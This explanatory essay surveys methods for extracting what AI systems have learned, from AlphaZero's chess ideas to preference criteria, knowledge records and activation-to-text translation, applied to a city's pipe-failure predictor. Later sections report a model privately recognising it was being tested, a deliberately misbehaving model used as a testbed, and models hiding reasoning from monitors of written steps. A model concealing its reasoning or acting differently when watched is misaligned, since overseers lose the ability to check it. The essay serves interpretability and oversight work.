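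As a neural network processes a position, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction among these numbers, so that the activations move further in that direction when the idea is present. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with continuations that it had considered and judged worse. They looked for a direction *v* that satisfied

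*v* · *a*⁺ ≥ *v* · *a*⁻

at each step, where *a*⁺ is the list of activations along the preferred line and *a*⁻ the list along a worse one. Among the directions that did this, they chose one that used as few of the numbers as possible. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the directions they found were no use for teaching. The researchers showed positions illustrating each idea to another AI player, and kept the idea only if the player got better at similar positions. They then dropped ideas that human games expressed as well as AlphaZero's games did. According to an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 out of every 1,000.

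The pupils were four leading grandmasters, among them current and former world champions. They first tried to solve puzzles built around the ideas, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles. Schut and colleagues report that the players found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching. In one position, most players would use a rook to continue the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back so that it can move its pieces to the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, even though it seems to give Black time to recover.

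This is encouraging, but four players is a very small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. The players were also scored on their agreement with AlphaZero. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's wins show that it plays well, but it would be a poor measure in a field where nobody knew whether the system was right.

The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas from examples. Schut and colleagues say the ideas are hard to label without oversimplifying them, and they can describe the one behind the queen's retreat only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. This supports Barnes's suspicion that showing often works better than telling. It also means a beginner couldn't have judged whether the ideas were sound by reading a list of them.

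Other research suggests that such ideas may be common. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They could read familiar human ideas, such as control of the centre, from its early stages of processing with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the later stages, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent.

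The official would learn poorly from the teaching method herself, but she could have it tried on an engineer. The vendor could choose twenty old mains that the system flagged for what seem to be similar internal reasons, and show the engineer their records and what happened to them. The engineer would then try to predict which of another set of mains had burst. A second engineer should study twenty flagged mains chosen at random and take the same test, to show how much of any improvement came from practice. If the first engineer did clearly better than the second, she would have learned part of the pattern, and she could go and look at Mill Street, which the system can't do.

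### How much a written rule leaves out

A large study of human judgement gives some idea of how much the city would lose by using a written guide in place of the system. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts. Their 42 tasks included predicting which stories readers would vote for, which papers reviewers would accept and which changes to a program its maintainers would adopt.

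For each task, they compared three ways of predicting the judgements. The first used only checks a program can run, such as whether software passes its tests. The second added criteria written in words, such as whether a story has tension that keeps the reader turning pages, and a language model scored each text on these criteria. The third was a model trained on the texts, the judgements and the criteria scores, so it could also pick up things nobody had put into words.

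They scored all three by AUC, the measure used for the sepsis model, where 0.5 is guessing. On votes for short stories on a Reddit forum, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share of the full model's skill that the criteria captured is therefore

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57

or 57 per cent. In software, maths, journalism and law, the share was typically at least 85 per cent. In humour, fiction and peer review, it was between 61 and 85 per cent. The averages conceal some large gaps, since the criteria missed up to 26 per cent on individual tasks in maths and up to 28 per cent in software. Jokes turned out to be easier to put into words than the researchers expected.

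Perhaps they just hadn't thought of enough criteria. To check this, they adapted a method that biologists use to estimate how many animals live in an area from how often they catch the same ones again. If a new round of searching mostly turns up criteria that earlier rounds had already found, few are probably left. They estimate that the missing criteria could add at most about

*G* × μ / (1 − μ)

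where *G* is the improvement from the last round and μ is the share of its proposals that were new. For instance, if the last round raised the AUC by 0.01 and a fifth of its proposals were new, the missing criteria would be worth about 0.0025. This assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to turn up early. On the story task, the estimated limit for written criteria was 0.668, hardly above the 0.665 they had already reached.

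The full model might also have done better by using irrelevant clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. When Spangher and colleagues removed or corrected for the clues they found, the gaps shrank but remained. They say they have ruled out several other explanations, but they don't claim that what remains is tacit knowledge.

When the full model and the written criteria disagreed about which of several papers would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. The gap between them tended to be wider where more people took part in each judgement. For example, the criteria captured 64 per cent of what the full model could predict about prizes for papers, but 58 per cent for citations.

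These figures probably make written rules look more useful to a layperson than they are. A language model applied the criteria, and one of the strongest for jokes was whether a joke was likely to spread. A language model has read a huge number of jokes that did spread, but a person might not know how to judge this. A written rule can tell readers to use a skill they already have without teaching it to those who lack it. The study also concerns what people like, so the percentages may not carry over to factual questions such as whether a pipe will burst.

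The official can use the same method here by having a colleague predict past bursts using only the written guide, then scoring the colleague's predictions and the system's on the same mains. If the guide reaches an AUC of 0.74 and the system 0.80, where chance is 0.50, the guide has captured 0.24/0.30, or 80 per cent, of the system's skill. The official can then decide whether being able to read the rules is worth losing the other 20 per cent.

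### Writing down what people have checked

A single guide to everything a system has learned may be too ambitious. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose recording one piece at a time. They observe that people leave most of what they know undocumented because writing it down isn't worth the trouble. Programmers, for example, document how to use their software but not how they found its bugs. AI systems pick up both good and bad habits of this kind from the traces people leave behind, and there is no source to check them against.

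They propose a short structured record, called a knowledge object, that contains a claim, the evidence for it, the conditions under which it applies, and a note of who has checked it. In their worked example, an AI assistant at a software company warns that a common way of sharing one database connection across a program causes errors when a website gets more than 100 requests a second. The record lists reports on 12 past failures and shows that an engineer named Alice has confirmed the claim for web services, but not for other kinds of program. Six weeks later, a colleague named Bob finds a case where the claim doesn't apply and adds it to the record.

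The AI system drafts these records from its work with people, such as code reviews and debugging sessions. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes checking practical, because the people who took part know what happened. They also expect it to save time, because when one senior engineer checks a claim, 99 others can see that she did. Less important claims could stay in the collection, marked as unchecked.

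Liu and colleagues report no test of this proposal. They rightly suggest that the first trials should measure whether checked records lead to fewer errors than unchecked ones. If Alice is wrong, 99 engineers may repeat her mistake with more confidence because her name is on the record. A record of who approved a claim also can't replace a record of how often the claim has held.

The format suits claims that can stand alone. A record might contain the claim that cast-iron mains near the old reservoir burst twice as often as others of the same age, the repairs that show it, and a note that nobody has checked this for mains laid after 1950. The official could follow that, and an engineer could correct it. But the Mill Street prediction may depend on hundreds of cues, each too weak to be worth its own record. The records also come from conversations, so they may not describe what the system relies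 on when it makes a prediction.

### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also try to turn activations directly into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns activations into an English description. The other receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the original activations. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activations.

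The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. Some of the descriptions showed that the model believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so, and other methods supported this. AI agents given the tool also did better than agents without it at finding out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The descriptions did become more informative as training went on, but they only have to be useful to another copy of the model, which might get information from a phrase that means nothing to a person. In imitative generalisation, the guide has to work for people, or for a model that imitates them. It would be worth adding a similar test here, in which people use the descriptions to predict what the model will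 do next.

Simpler tools have also improved. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read out which concepts a model is representing partway through its processing. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they call this result preliminary.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how the company's models work internally. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now gives more weight to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses such tools in the monitors it runs on its models. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.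 Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

Lindsey argues that this is urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

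These tools would not help much with Mill Street. The translation method starts with copies of the model under study, so that model must be able to write, but the pipe system only turns rows of data into probabilities. If the city used a language model to investigate its pipes, the tools might reveal that the model had inferred which answer the official wanted, but they would be less likely to show whether it could accurately predict which pipes were about to fail.

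### Whether the model uses the pattern people extracted

Suppose the vendor produces a guide and says it describes how the system works. The guide might give the same answer as the system for nearly every main in the city and still describe a different pattern, just as the dog rule and the snow rule are different but give the same answer for every husky on snow.

To tell two such rules apart, someone has to find or make a case where they give different answers, such as a photograph of a husky on grass or of snow without a dog. For the pipe system, the vendor could convert one main's diameter from inches to millimetres and run the prediction again, as with the deleted leak. If the prediction changes and the guide doesn't mention units, the guide is incomplete.

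Researchers with access to the inside of a model can intervene more directly. If one part of a network is labelled as detecting ears, they can switch that part off and see whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs with distinctive ears. If it doesn't, the part may respond to ears without influencing the verdict, or another part may have compensated for its loss.

Researchers can also test the extraction method on a model in which they have planted a known pattern. The deliberately misaligned model served this purpose, much as the fake signals did for the gravitational-wave detectors. The vendor could train a copy of the pipe system on records with an invented rule added, such as extra bursts on streets whose names begin with M, and check whether the rule appears in the guide. If the rule is missing, the official has little reason to be reassured by a guide that contains nothing strange.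 If the rule appears, she has some evidence that the method finds rules of that kind, though the patterns a system learns by itself may be much less tidy.

Spangher and colleagues measured what their written criteria had missed by trying to reconstruct the full model's scores from those criteria. They couldn't reconstruct a large part of its ranking. On the story task, adding that leftover part to the criteria closed 85 per cent of the gap in accuracy, so it was mostly useful information rather than noise.

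What the system really bases its predictions on matters less if the city stops using the system. Barnes compares imitative generalisation to a proposal called Microscope AI, in which people train a model, study what it has learned, and apply that knowledge themselves without deploying the model. The official would then rely on the guide alone. She could test the guide blind and judge it by its error rate, even if the system had reached its predictions in some other way. The city would lose anything the system had learned that couldn't be put into the guide.

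The official can find out how much that is by looking at old mains where the two gave different results. Suppose the system flagged 100 mains that the guide would have passed. If one of them burst, which is the city's average rate, the extra flags were worthless. If 15 burst, the system was using something that isn't in the guide, and an engineer trying to identify it could start with those 15.
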